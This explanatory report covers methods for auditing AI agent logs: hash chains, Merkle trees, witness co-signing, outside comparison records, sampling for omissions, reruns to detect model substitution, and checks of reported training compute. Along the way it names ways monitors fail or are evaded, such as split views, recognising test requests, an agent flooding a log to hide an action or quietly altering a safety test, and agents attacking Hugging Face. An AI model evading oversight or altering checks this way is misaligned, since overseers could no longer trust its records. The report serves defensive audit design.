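The basic method comes from work on dating documents. In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a service that would link the hashes of its customers' documents in a list. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) explains that nobody can feasibly insert, replace or delete anything in such a list. In a log built this way, the software calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous hash, so every hash depends on all earlier entries.

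Suppose a developer logs that its agent tried to leave its assigned folder 12, 7 and 20 times in three test runs. In a toy version, the software adds each new number to the previous hash, squares the sum, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder as the new hash. The first run has no previous hash, so the software squares 12 to get 144, which leaves a remainder of 43. The second hash is 76, the remainder from (43 + 7)², and the third is 25, the remainder from (76 + 20)².

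| Run | Attempts logged | Original hash | Hash after someone changes the 7 to a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 7 | 76 | 5 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 19 |

If someone changes the 7 to a 2, an auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 5 instead of 76. The editor could replace the 76 with a 5, but then the third hash would be wrong. If the editor replaces that too, the whole chain fits together again, and only someone who wrote down the 25 beforehand can tell. (In this toy version, changing the 7 to an 8 would also go unnoticed, because 51 squared leaves 76 too. Real hash functions make such matches impractical to find.)

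A checkpoint, like each of the 25 here, is a signed hash of a log's entire contents at one moment. Like any stored hash, it has to be kept where the developer can't alter it. As Zhao notes, a valid signature on the log doesn't prove that the chain wasn't rewritten, because whoever holds the signing key can also sign a rewritten chain.

A hash chain is weakest at its end, because no later entry contains the last entry's hash. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 agent actions. The chain alone exposed the change at nine positions, but not at the last entry.

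### A tree of eight entries

Checking one old entry in a chain is slow, because the auditor has to recalculate every link between that entry and the latest checkpoint. Bayer and colleagues shortened the work by arranging the hashes in a tree, a structure that Ralph Merkle had used earlier for a directory of encryption keys.

```
                  root
             /            \
          1–4              5–8
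         /    \           /    \
       1–2    3–4       5–6    7–8
       / \    / \       / \    / \
      1   2  3   4     5   6  7   8
```

Each number in the bottom row stands for the hash of one log entry. Each item above that row is the hash of the two items directly below it joined together. The root therefore depends on all eight entries, and the developer signs it as the checkpoint.

Suppose an auditor holds the root and wants to confirm that entry 3 is in the log. The developer supplies entry 3 and the hashes 4, 1–2 and 5–8. The auditor then works upwards:

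1. Hash entry 3 and join the result with 4 to get 3–4.
2. Join 1–2 with 3–4 to get 1–4.
3. Join 1–4 with 5–8 to get the root.

If the result matches the checkpoint, entry 3 was in the log when the developer signed the checkpoint. The auditor can confirm this without seeing any other entry, which protects other users' privacy when the log contains conversations.

An auditor also needs to know that nobody changed old entries between two checkpoints. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) shows how to prove this without sending the whole log. Suppose the earlier checkpoint covered six entries and the later one covers eight. The developer supplies the hashes of entries 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The auditor joins 1–4 with 5–6 and checks the result against the old root, then joins 5–6 with 7–8 to get 5–8, joins 1–4 with that, and checks the result against the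 new root. If both match, the first six entries are identical in the two logs. A developer who had changed entry 2 between the checkpoints would need one hash of 1–4 to match the old root and a different one to match the new root, but can supply only one.

These proofs stay small because each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold. Thirty levels hold about 1.07 billion entries, so an inclusion proof for a log that size needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes in total. A proof that a later log extends an earlier one needs at most one more hash. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach compared a 3 KB proof from their prototype with the 800 MB that a chain might require.

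Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates used to verify websites' identities, uses the same kind of tree. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) says the system now protects billions of certificates.

### Showing different logs to different people

A developer could show different versions of a log to different parties, which is called a split view. For example, entry 5 might record a failed safety test in the auditor's version and a pass in a customer's version. Each version has its own signed root, and every proof the developer supplies for that version will match its root. Bindschaedler and colleagues created a second version of a log from each of ten positions. Neither the chain nor the tree exposed any of these second versions, but comparing them with checkpoints already published on a blockchain exposed all ten.

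The auditor and the customer can discover a split view by comparing checkpoints. If the developer has signed two different roots for the same eight entries, the signatures prove it. If one checkpoint covers eight entries and the other twelve, they can ask for a proof that the longer log extends the shorter, and the developer won't be able to provide one. But an auditor and a customer may never meet. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) explains that the designers of Certificate Transparency recognised this danger and wanted readers to compare checkpoints, but left the method to later work. Syta and colleagues later proposed using witnesses. The NovaFabric system, which records agent runs, adopts their approach.

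A witness is an outside party that stores or co-signs checkpoints. Before signing, it checks that the new checkpoint extends the last one it signed. It needs only each checkpoint's root and number of entries, plus the short proof, so the developer doesn't have to show it any conversations or trade secrets.

Readers reject any checkpoint without enough witness signatures. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures. Two conflicting checkpoints would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If readers required only two signatures, the developer could get two honest witnesses to sign one history and two others to sign a conflicting one.

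Witnesses help only if someone checks the log against what they signed. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor and require the programs that submit events to immediately pass each new checkpoint to auditors.

### Replacing and erasing keys

An intruder who steals a signing key could use it to forge entries dated before the break-in. To prevent this, the logging machine can replace its key regularly and erase the old one. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) develops the theory of keys that change this way, and *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a logging method for machines that an attacker might capture.

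In a simple version, the logging machine and a trusted computer elsewhere share a secret key on Monday. The machine uses the key to calculate a tag for each entry, which nobody without the key can do. At midnight it hashes Monday's key to get Tuesday's, then erases Monday's. An intruder who breaks in on Thursday finds Thursday's key and can calculate Friday's, but not Wednesday's, because nobody can feasibly run the hash function backwards. The trusted computer still has Monday's key, so it can calculate the later keys and check every tag.

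The intruder can forge Thursday's entries, including those written before the break-in, so changing the key more often protects more of the log. The intruder could also delete the most recent entries, and the trusted computer would detect this only if it had a record of how many entries there had been.

None of this protects an auditor from the developer, who owns the machine and could secretly keep a copy of Monday's key. The auditor can't verify that the developer has erased every copy, though copying would be harder if the key never left a piece of hardware.

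### False and missing entries that pass every check

Even a log with a tree, witnesses and changing keys can mislead an auditor in several ways.

| What happened | Why the checks still pass |
|---|---|
| The software recorded a test as passed when it had failed | The hash and signature fit the false entry |
| The agent acted through a program that bypasses the log | There is no entry to check |
| Staff changed an entry before the next checkpoint | The checkpoint fixes the changed version |
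| An intruder wrote entries after taking over the machine | The intruder had the current key |
| An administrator rebuilt the whole log, and nobody outside held a checkpoint | The new log is consistent with itself |
| One person requested and approved an action with two different keys | Both signatures are genuine |

The designers of these systems acknowledge most of these limits. Seyedkazemi Ardebili writes that someone who holds a signing key can sign a false record and no later check will detect it. Zhang excludes attackers with full control of the computer from the threat model. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not aim for a complete log, because their recorder does not capture actions that bypass it.

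### What it costs to log an AI agent this way

Several 2026 designs apply these methods to AI systems. *AuditWeave* describes a hash-chained log for AI-assisted work. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao) presents a signed, fixed-size record for uses such as clinical trials. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane) describes RuntimeGuard-AI, which records whether a policy allowed each request. Zhang's PunkGo combines a tree-based log with limits on what an agent may change.

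| Design | Measured cost per event |
|---|---|
| *AuditWeave* | About 0.02 milliseconds (44,600 events a second on one processor core) |
| Kao | 0.03 milliseconds |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 0.05 milliseconds and 512 bytes, against 0.02 milliseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log |
| Beshane | 0.14 milliseconds, or 16 milliseconds if the request waits for storage |
| Zhang | Under 1.3 milliseconds, including permission checks |

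The tests ran on different machines and measured different work, so the table can't be used to rank the designs. It does show that hashing takes little time and storage. AuditWeave's chained log took 93 times as long as adding entries to a plain list, but that is still short compared with a call to a model, which usually takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, an agent that took 10,000 actions would add about 5 MB to the log.

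Ordinary software faults may be a bigger problem than the overhead of hashing. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested what happened when several programs wrote to the same log at once. The log lost 9.66% of its records without warning when two programs wrote to it, and 31.32% when eight did. Beshane and Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by passing all records through a single writer, which puts them in order.

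### Whether an action may proceed before its record is safe

When a program writes to a file, the computer often holds the data in memory briefly before storing it permanently. If the power fails before the data is stored, the record is lost, even though the agent may already have taken the recorded action, such as sending an email. Beshane argues that no design can both let an action proceed at once and guarantee that its record survives a crash.

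In Beshane's main test, the system answered a request in 0.14 milliseconds and handled about 27,000 requests a second when it didn't wait for records to reach permanent storage. When it waited, each request took 16 milliseconds and the system handled about 242 a second. Running more requests in parallel didn't help, because the system stores records one at a time to keep them in order. The system gives the caller a signed receipt that shows whether the record had reached permanent storage.

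A delay of 16 milliseconds hardly matters for one agent. But if 1,200 agents, the number in the July incident, shared a log limited to 242 records a second, each could act only about once every five seconds. The developer could give groups of agents separate logs, but an investigator would then find it harder to tell which agent acted first.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili makes the opposite choice with NovaFabric, which never makes an agent wait and drops or summarises events if its local storage fills up. A fault in the logging system therefore can't stop the agent's work. But an agent could fill the log with harmless actions and then do something it wanted to hide.

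A developer could make agents wait for the software to store their request only before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email, deleting a file or changing someone's permissions. The software would store the result after the action. If the machine crashed in between, an auditor would find a request without a result and know what to investigate.

### Which events to record

Bindschaedler and colleagues record eight things about each action:

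- the action the model proposed
- the safety rules that the system checked, and the results
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the documents and computing environment the agent used
- the versions of the software
- any other agent that delegated the task

Separate fields make a log much easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search for safety-rule checks returned 79 matches, of which only one was correct. A search of the proper field returned only that match. The researchers designed both the incident and the questions, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

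They deliberately leave out the model's written reasoning because it differs between models, may contain private information or trade secrets, and may be something the model's provider forbids customers to log. But METR used the agents' reasoning to work out why they attacked Hugging Face. A developer could store the reasoning separately under stricter access rules and put its hash in the log, so that an investigator could later check that nobody had edited it.

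### How often to publish checkpoints, and who should hold them

Staff can rewrite recent entries without leaving a trace until the developer publishes the next checkpoint. If checkpoints are published every hour on the hour and an incident happens at 14:05, staff have 55 minutes to change the entries about it. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated what more frequent checkpoints would cost on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and on a cheaper network built on top of it. They assumed one event a second and an Ethereum coin price of $2,500.

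| Events per checkpoint | Time between checkpoints | Cost per 100,000 events on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

Drawing on experience at a company that builds such systems, Kao suggests publishing a checkpoint for each high-stakes decision and a shared checkpoint for each group of routine events. Grouping makes checkpoints for the routine events 10 to 100 times cheaper. A developer might also delay a checkpoint after an incident to gain time, so the contract should fix the schedule, and someone outside the developer's company should report any missed checkpoint.

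Most audits don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend one mainly for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed in advance on a neutral party. When organisations have agreed on one, a public log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. Bayer and colleagues suggested printing a daily root in a newspaper, because libraries in many places would keep copies.

For an AI audit, the developer could send each checkpoint to the auditor and to a second holder, such as a regulator or a large customer. The second copy matters if the auditor loses a checkpoint or wants to keep the developer's business. A cloud account that the developer rents is not enough, because the developer may be able to delete its contents. The auditor should also get the developer's public key from somewhere other than the log. Beshane's software does not accept a key just because it came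 with a signature, since a forger could supply both.

### Erasing personal data while keeping the hashes

Privacy law may require a company to erase a user's data, but removing an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks the chain. The solution is to encrypt each prompt and answer and store them outside the log, which contains only their hash and a few other fields, such as the time. When the developer deletes the encrypted text, or every copy of the key that unlocks it, nobody can read the conversation, but the log still passes its checks.

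The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026), which controls what agents may do, applies this on a schedule. It clears the encrypted content of entries after their retention period ends, but keeps the entries themselves and adds a new one to record the erasure. This gives an auditor much of the deletion record that the plaintiffs in the OpenAI case lacked. But the auditor can no longer read the conversation, so a claim about what it contained may become impossible to settle.

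Someone who tries every possibility can still recover predictable data, such as a phone number, from its hash. Adding a long random number to the data before hashing prevents this, as it does for the hash of a test plan, but the developer must erase that number along with the data.

Deleting a key also doesn't always make an event permanently unreadable. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, every event has its own key, so a developer can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand. But the software calculates these keys from a key for the whole batch, which it calculates from a master secret. A developer that deletes only an event's key can therefore calculate it again. Deleting the encrypted text is safer, if the developer also deletes it from every backup. The researchers don't claim that their method satisfies EU data protection law, partly because the fields that remain in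 the log may still identify someone.

Sometimes a developer needs to remove only a password or a name from a log. NovaFabric's scanner removes such secrets and adds a signed record of where it found them. In one test, the scanner removed all 14 kinds of planted credential and left nine harmless lookalikes alone. The signed record does not show any secrets that the scanner missed.

### The US rule for stockbrokers' records

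US stockbrokers keep their own records but must by law make changes to them detectable. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to keep many business records for three or six years, depending on the type. Until the SEC amended the rule in 2022, brokers that kept these records electronically had to use storage that prevents anyone from overwriting or erasing them. They may now instead use a system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it, so that an examiner can recreate the original record.

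The rule also requires a broker to provide records promptly when the SEC asks for them. A senior executive or an outside party with access to the records must also promise in writing to provide them. Under a similar rule for AI, a named executive would be responsible for producing an agent's logs, and the developer would keep them for years rather than OpenAI's usual 30 days. A contract that borrows the SEC's wording should use the current text of the rule.

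The SEC doesn't require hash chains or outside witnesses, so a broker's own software can write the audit trail. An administrator with enough control over that software might be able to rewrite the trail. An AI rule could reduce this risk by requiring developers to send regular log checkpoints to a regulator.

Neither an audit trail nor a checkpoint would reveal a message that never entered the system. The SEC has fined many large financial firms because their staff discussed business in private text messages that the firms did not keep.

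## Testing whether a log leaves anything out

Zhao proves that signatures, hash chains and checkpoints over a party's own entries can't establish that the entries are complete. The brokers' missing text messages are one example of this general problem.

The proof builds on the two histories with identical logs. In one of them, the agent takes a forbidden action and leaves it out of its log. The logging software hashes and signs only the entries it receives, so every hash, signature and checkpoint is the same in both histories, and an honest witness would sign in both cases.

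The argument holds only if an extra action could happen without changing any independent record the auditor reads. A gateway that logs every email removes that possibility for emails.

Integrity checks can detect when someone has cut entries from the end of a log. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening system for genetic design in which the verifier can check the log against a final hash and an entry count kept outside it. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes recorders that agents don't control, which would number every event on five channels, including calls to models and tools. A jump from 42 to 44 would reveal a missing event, but an action outside those channels would never get a number and so would leave no gap.

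### An outside log of the 28 falsified runs

In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, all 28 falsified runs passed the harness's own hash-chain check, but a second log, which the team kept outside the harness, exposed them all.

Any harness has to call the model and act on a computer, so the team recorded both the calls and the actions. The harness could reach the model only through a proxy, a program that copied each request and reply. Other software logged every process that started and every file that changed. A script then compared these outside records with the harness's own log and found every omitted reply and every invented sentence.

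This was the easiest test, because the researchers knew what they had falsified. They then ran harder tests, giving the script one unfamiliar record at a time.

| Test | Altered records found | Unaltered records flagged as containing false text |
|---|---|---|
| Records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with exceptions added later |
| A third company's model, with all rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

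The exceptions cover text that a harness may legitimately write or handle itself. The researchers added some of them after reading the first set of records, so the figure of 1 in 115 makes the script look better than it is. The second test is better evidence. There the script also correctly reported missing content in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, from which SWE-agent had dropped the model's calls.

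Careful reading was a less reliable way to identify altered records. One AI reviewer identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Another identified 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the originals. Human volunteers, with three assigned to each record, identified 37% of the altered ones by majority vote.

The team also gave an AI model the script's rules and asked it to add falsehoods that the script would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded. A one-line change that let each sentence count only once stopped the reuse from working.

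If a harness changes a failed test to a pass before the model sees the result, the false line enters both the harness's record and the log of model traffic, so comparing the two does not reveal the change. The log of processes exposed the change in all 11 runs where it happened, because it recorded the test program's failing exit code. But a run's last tool output never goes back to the model, so the outside log has only the exit code for that output. The results also come only from short tasks, of seven minutes or less.

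The biggest assumption is that whoever runs the outside log is honest. To test it, the researchers obtained the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their log exactly.

### Comparing two records in both directions

Suppose an agent's log lists 390 emails for March and the mail gateway's log lists 400. The auditor matches the entries by a shared identifier or, if there isn't one, by recipient, attachment hash and time. If 380 match, 20 emails appear only in the gateway's log and 10 only in the agent's. The 20 may be omissions from the agent's log, and the 10 may be failed deliveries, fabricated entries or gaps in the gateway's log.

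Some mismatches will have harmless explanations, such as an email sent just before midnight on 31 March and delivered in April. The auditor should list the acceptable reasons before comparing the logs. Otherwise, the auditor may be tempted to keep adding exceptions until the differences disappear.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many emails both logs missed. If all 390 emails in the agent's log are real, the gateway recorded 380 of them, or 97.4%. If it recorded the same share of all emails, the total was about 410.5. The two logs together list 410, so the expected number missing from both is about half an email. This estimate holds only if the two logs miss emails independently. An agent that deliberately avoids both logs could send hundreds of emails without changing the estimate.

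### Where to find a second record

| Source | Writer | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network gateway | The IT team of the developer or its customer | Connections and emails absent from the agent's log | Traffic by another route, and often the content of encrypted traffic |
| Bills | The model provider or cloud company | More use than the logs account for | Which request is missing, and use that nobody pays for |
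| Cloud provider's logs | The cloud company | Machines started, or stored files opened | What anyone asked the model, and machines the developer owns |
| Users' own copies | The users or their software | Conversations absent from the developer's log | Users who kept nothing or don't come forward |
| The other party's records | A bank, website or recipient of an email | Payments, uploads and messages | Actions with no outside recipient |

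Bills are useful for testing whether a log is complete because the provider and the customer both have a reason to check them. If a customer paid for 1.2 billion tokens and the logs add up to 1.17 billion, someone has to explain the 30 million token difference. Total chip use can serve as a similar check.

Users' copies are better for proving that a particular conversation is missing than for estimating how many are missing, because people with a complaint are more likely to volunteer their copies. Any second record also creates another store of personal data. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs.

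Some second records are not fully independent. When METR traced 100 message-board posts to the agents that wrote them, OpenAI had supplied both sets of data. Comparing two records from the same company can still show that something is missing from one of them, as it did at Facebook and Tesla.

### Facebook's missing users

Through a research group called Social Science One, Facebook gave academics a dataset on how people interacted with links on its site. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (The New York Times, September 2021) reported that the dataset covered only about half of the company's US users. The researchers had used it for two years without knowing this, according to Feinberg in The Independent.

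Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found that a dataset Facebook had given researchers did not match the company's "Widely Viewed Content Report", according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). Facebook had left everyone whose political leanings it couldn't detect out of the dataset.

The dataset's size, about 10 trillion cells, didn't make up for the missing people, because they behaved differently from the rest. In an addendum to their earlier study of the data, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) recalculated the share of clicks that went to fake news in December 2018. It fell from 10% to 7% once Facebook restored the missing users. The estimate from a representative panel was 2.5%. Most of the remaining difference arose because the dataset included only links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times, a limit researchers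 knew about. The missing users had made Facebook look worse than it was, so an auditor shouldn't assume that missing data always favours the company that left it out.

### The crash data Tesla said it didn't have

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system killed Naibel Benavides Leon in Key Largo, Florida, and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car automatically uploaded a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla then told the victims' lawyers for years that it didn't have the snapshot.

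The police had kept the car's Autopilot computer. In October 2024, a hacker working for the plaintiffs opened a copy of its contents and within minutes found data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Thadani and Siddiqui make clear that the hacker, who did not testify, found the data, although Electrek (2025) credits Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' expert witness, who testified about it.

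Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling "clumsy" and denied that it had hidden anything. The judge found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered it to pay the cost of recovering the data. In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million. The case went to appeal, and in July 2026 three state attorneys general asked the court to overturn or reduce the award, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported.

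The plaintiffs nearly lost this evidence when Tesla proposed switching the computer on to see what it held. Moore said that would start automatic processes that put the snapshot at risk. An investigator should copy a device's storage before anyone powers it up. The copied data may still be hard to read. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), safety specialist Koopman describes a memory card behind the dashboard that can hold data going back to the car's purchase, in a proprietary format that is "super painful" to extract. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened access so much that he couldn't recover the data from a similar crash today.

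Facebook and Tesla had each produced both records. The second record was useful because the company could no longer change it. Facebook had published its report, and the police had the car's computer.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose an auditor draws 100 events at random from a second record and finds all of them in the developer's log. If the log lacked 3% of events, the chance of finding all 100 would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the missing share is below about 3%. With 1,000 successful checks, the limit falls to about 0.3%, which could still mean 30,000 missing events in a log of 10 million.

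To test whether a developer's log leaves anything out, an auditor has to sample entries from a second record of the same activity and check that each one appears in the log. Sampling from the log itself can't reveal missing entries, because everything sampled is already there.

If no second record exists, the auditor can create one by sending test requests and keeping copies. Suppose the logging software drops 1% of entries at random. The chance that all 300 test requests are logged is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the auditor has a 95% chance of exposing the loss. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) gives the general formula for the chance of detection, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the share of bad records and k is the number of checks. With 3,200 checks, an auditor has a 96% chance of catching a developer that misreports 0.1% of its records. The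 size of the log hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

These figures depend on random checks and unrecognisable test requests, and a developer can defeat either by accident or on purpose:

- The developer recognises the test requests. If it spots 270 of the 300 and makes sure to log them, only 30 test anything, and the chance of exposing a 1% loss falls from 95% to 26%. If it spots them all, the chance is zero.
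- The losses come in a block. An outage of about seven hours loses 1% of a month's entries. If the auditor sends all 300 requests within a few minutes, the chance that they fall in the outage is only about 1%.
- The losses depend on content. If the software drops only conversations in which the model gave dangerous advice, 300 harmless requests will all appear in the log.
- The developer chooses the 100 events for the auditor to check, or supplies a list that covers only one of its products. The 3% limit then says nothing about the rest.

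An auditor should send test requests from ordinary paid accounts, at random times and through every product in scope. Some should resemble the conversations the developer would least like to keep. The developer should hand over a checkpoint of its log before it learns which requests were tests. Otherwise, it could add any missing tests to the log afterwards.

### Running logged requests again

A log can contain every request and still be wrong about which model answered. For example, a provider might save money by serving a compressed version of the model it advertises. An auditor who has the model's files can test this by rerunning some of the logged requests.

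The model scores the candidates for each token, and the software usually adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. A number called the seed determines the noise. With the same model, prompt, settings and seed, a rerun should in theory produce the same answer. The auditor can feed in the whole recorded answer so that the model scores every position at once, which is much faster than generating the answer one token at a time.

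Reruns can differ because computers round their results, which makes the order of addition matter. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. But if it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. AI chips add huge numbers of values in parallel, and the order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip processes together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with the random noise switched off and gave 80 different answers.

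An auditor therefore needs a tolerance. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save the 128 largest values from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, in compressed form. The auditor recalculates these values and counts how many differ in their exponent, the part of a number that gives its rough size. The rerun fails if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the finer digits are too far apart.

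| Rerun | Values that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on different chips or software | At most 28 |
| Same model with a hidden instruction added to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

With the limit at 38, TOPLOC produced no false positives or false negatives. The researchers chose the limit after seeing results like these, so an auditor shouldn't expect zero errors everywhere. They also say small changes to a prompt or a slightly retrained model are much harder to detect.

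TOPLOC has a more serious weakness for someone checking a log. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any answer, run the correct model over that text and save the resulting values. The rerun would match those values even though the model never produced the answer.

Their own main method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of words by measuring how far each recorded token was from being selected under the logged seed. In honest reruns, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. The auditor sets the tolerance from trusted runs on acceptable hardware. The researchers evaluated the method at a false alarm rate of 1%, and it separated a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler change, which compressed only the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the researchers pooled honest runs from different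 chips, the standard version could not reliably detect a small change in one model's randomness setting.

Token-DiFR needs the random seed, which many providers don't reveal. A customer can avoid needing it by turning the randomness off, but only for a model whose files are public. This gives a dishonest provider another way to recognise a test, so it could serve the full model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

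Work from 2026 suggests that auditors may often need no tolerance. Cankaya found that standard software gave results identical to the last bit under the same conditions, except in some cases that used an operation whose order changes from run to run. The log has to include the type of chip, the exact model files, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together at each step. Cankaya also reproduced the results of several NVIDIA chips on ordinary processors, though only for a small model. *Vosti* (2026) describes software designed to give identical results however it groups the requests. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a way for auditors to reproduce the differences between chips.

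Exact reruns may expose some omissions. Suppose the log lists four requests that a chip processed together, but the auditor can reproduce the model's internal values only by assuming there were five. An unrecorded request probably ran alongside the four. This test works only if the provider saved a hash of the internal values, because the extra request may not change the words of the answer. It would still miss many omissions, because some group sizes give identical results and a request that ran separately doesn't affect the others.

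All of these methods require the model's files. For a closed model, the auditor would have to work inside the developer's systems or trust the developer to do the rerun. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes checking proprietary models by recalculating their work in blocks, and finds that longer blocks accumulate larger rounding errors.

### Internal use of models

When a developer's staff use an unreleased model, most of the outside sources are unavailable. No customer has a copy of the conversation or a bill for it, and the developer usually runs the network. Dai and colleagues used the provider's copies to confirm their outside log, but that wouldn't help here, because a laboratory running its own agents on its own model is also the provider. The researchers accept that without a copy the operator can't change, their log is only a consistency check under the operator's control.

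Some internal activity leaves traces outside the developer's systems. An agent that attacks another company appears in that company's logs, as in the Hugging Face incident, and a cloud provider may know when rented machines were running. Neither source would reveal an agent quietly changing a safety test on a machine the developer owns.

An auditor with an employee's account could test the logging of the internal tools that staff use by planting requests in them. This would not test the logging of a model that an engineer had copied to a research machine. To cover that machine too, someone outside the company would have to run the recording proxy, and the developer would have to show that no computer able to run the model could bypass it.

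## Checking reported computing power

Developers train models on machines they own or rent, where customers cannot see the runs. Laws in the EU and several US states still impose duties once a run exceeds a set amount of computation, and the developer calculates how much the run used.

Lawmakers use training computation as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before a run begins, when there is no model to test. Larger runs have also tended to produce more capable models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), part of the European Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, analyses training computation as a rough substitute for measuring capability. It is rough because two developers can get very different models from the same amount of computation, and because the total leaves out the computing power a model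 uses when answering, which helped o3 achieve its high FrontierMath score.

### Two ways to calculate one run

Erben and colleagues describe a method based on the hardware and another based on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

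The parameter method needs no information about the chips:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A standard dense language model uses every parameter to process each token. This takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters during training takes about four more. If the invented model has half a trillion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^25 operations.

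The parameter formula and the hardware formula give answers that differ by less than 4%, but this agreement may mean little. Developers often calculate utilisation from the parameter formula: they divide the number of operations the processed tokens required by the number the chips could have done. If a developer then puts that utilisation into the hardware formula, the result is the parameter formula's answer again. An auditor needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as a short test run on the same machines.

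Peak speed can also mislead. A chip may be twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and its manufacturer may double the advertised figure again by assuming that many of the numbers are zero. An auditor who uses the wrong figure will be off by a factor of two or four.

The parameter method can mislead in a similar way. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parameters, called the active parameters. If the invented model used 50 billion of its 500 billion parameters for each token, the run would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the first answer and below the EU's main threshold. Auditors therefore need to check the developer's figure for active parameters against the model's files.

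Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to try both methods on a real model. Its 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens give 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta reported. Meta also reported 30.84 million chip-hours and a utilisation of 38% to 43%. With a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, the hardware method gives between 4.2 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10% to 24% above the reported figure. The extra hours could have gone on restarts or other work, so a gap of this size is a reason to ask questions but isn't evidence of a false report.

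### Which computation counts

The choice of what to include in the formulas is easier to abuse than the formulas themselves. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model also did the work listed in the other rows below.

| Work | How much | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 20 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | The model writes 10 trillion tokens of attempted answers and trains on 5 trillion of them | 2.5 × 10^25 |
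| Synthetic data | An older model of the same size writes 12 trillion tokens of training text | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Abandoned runs | About 12 days on all 20,000 chips | 0.8 × 10^25 |
| Total | | 10.5 × 10^25 |

(Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, because the model isn't adjusting anything. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, the writing therefore took 1.0 × 10^25 and the training 1.5 × 10^25. Someone who applied only the formula for training would miss the writing.)

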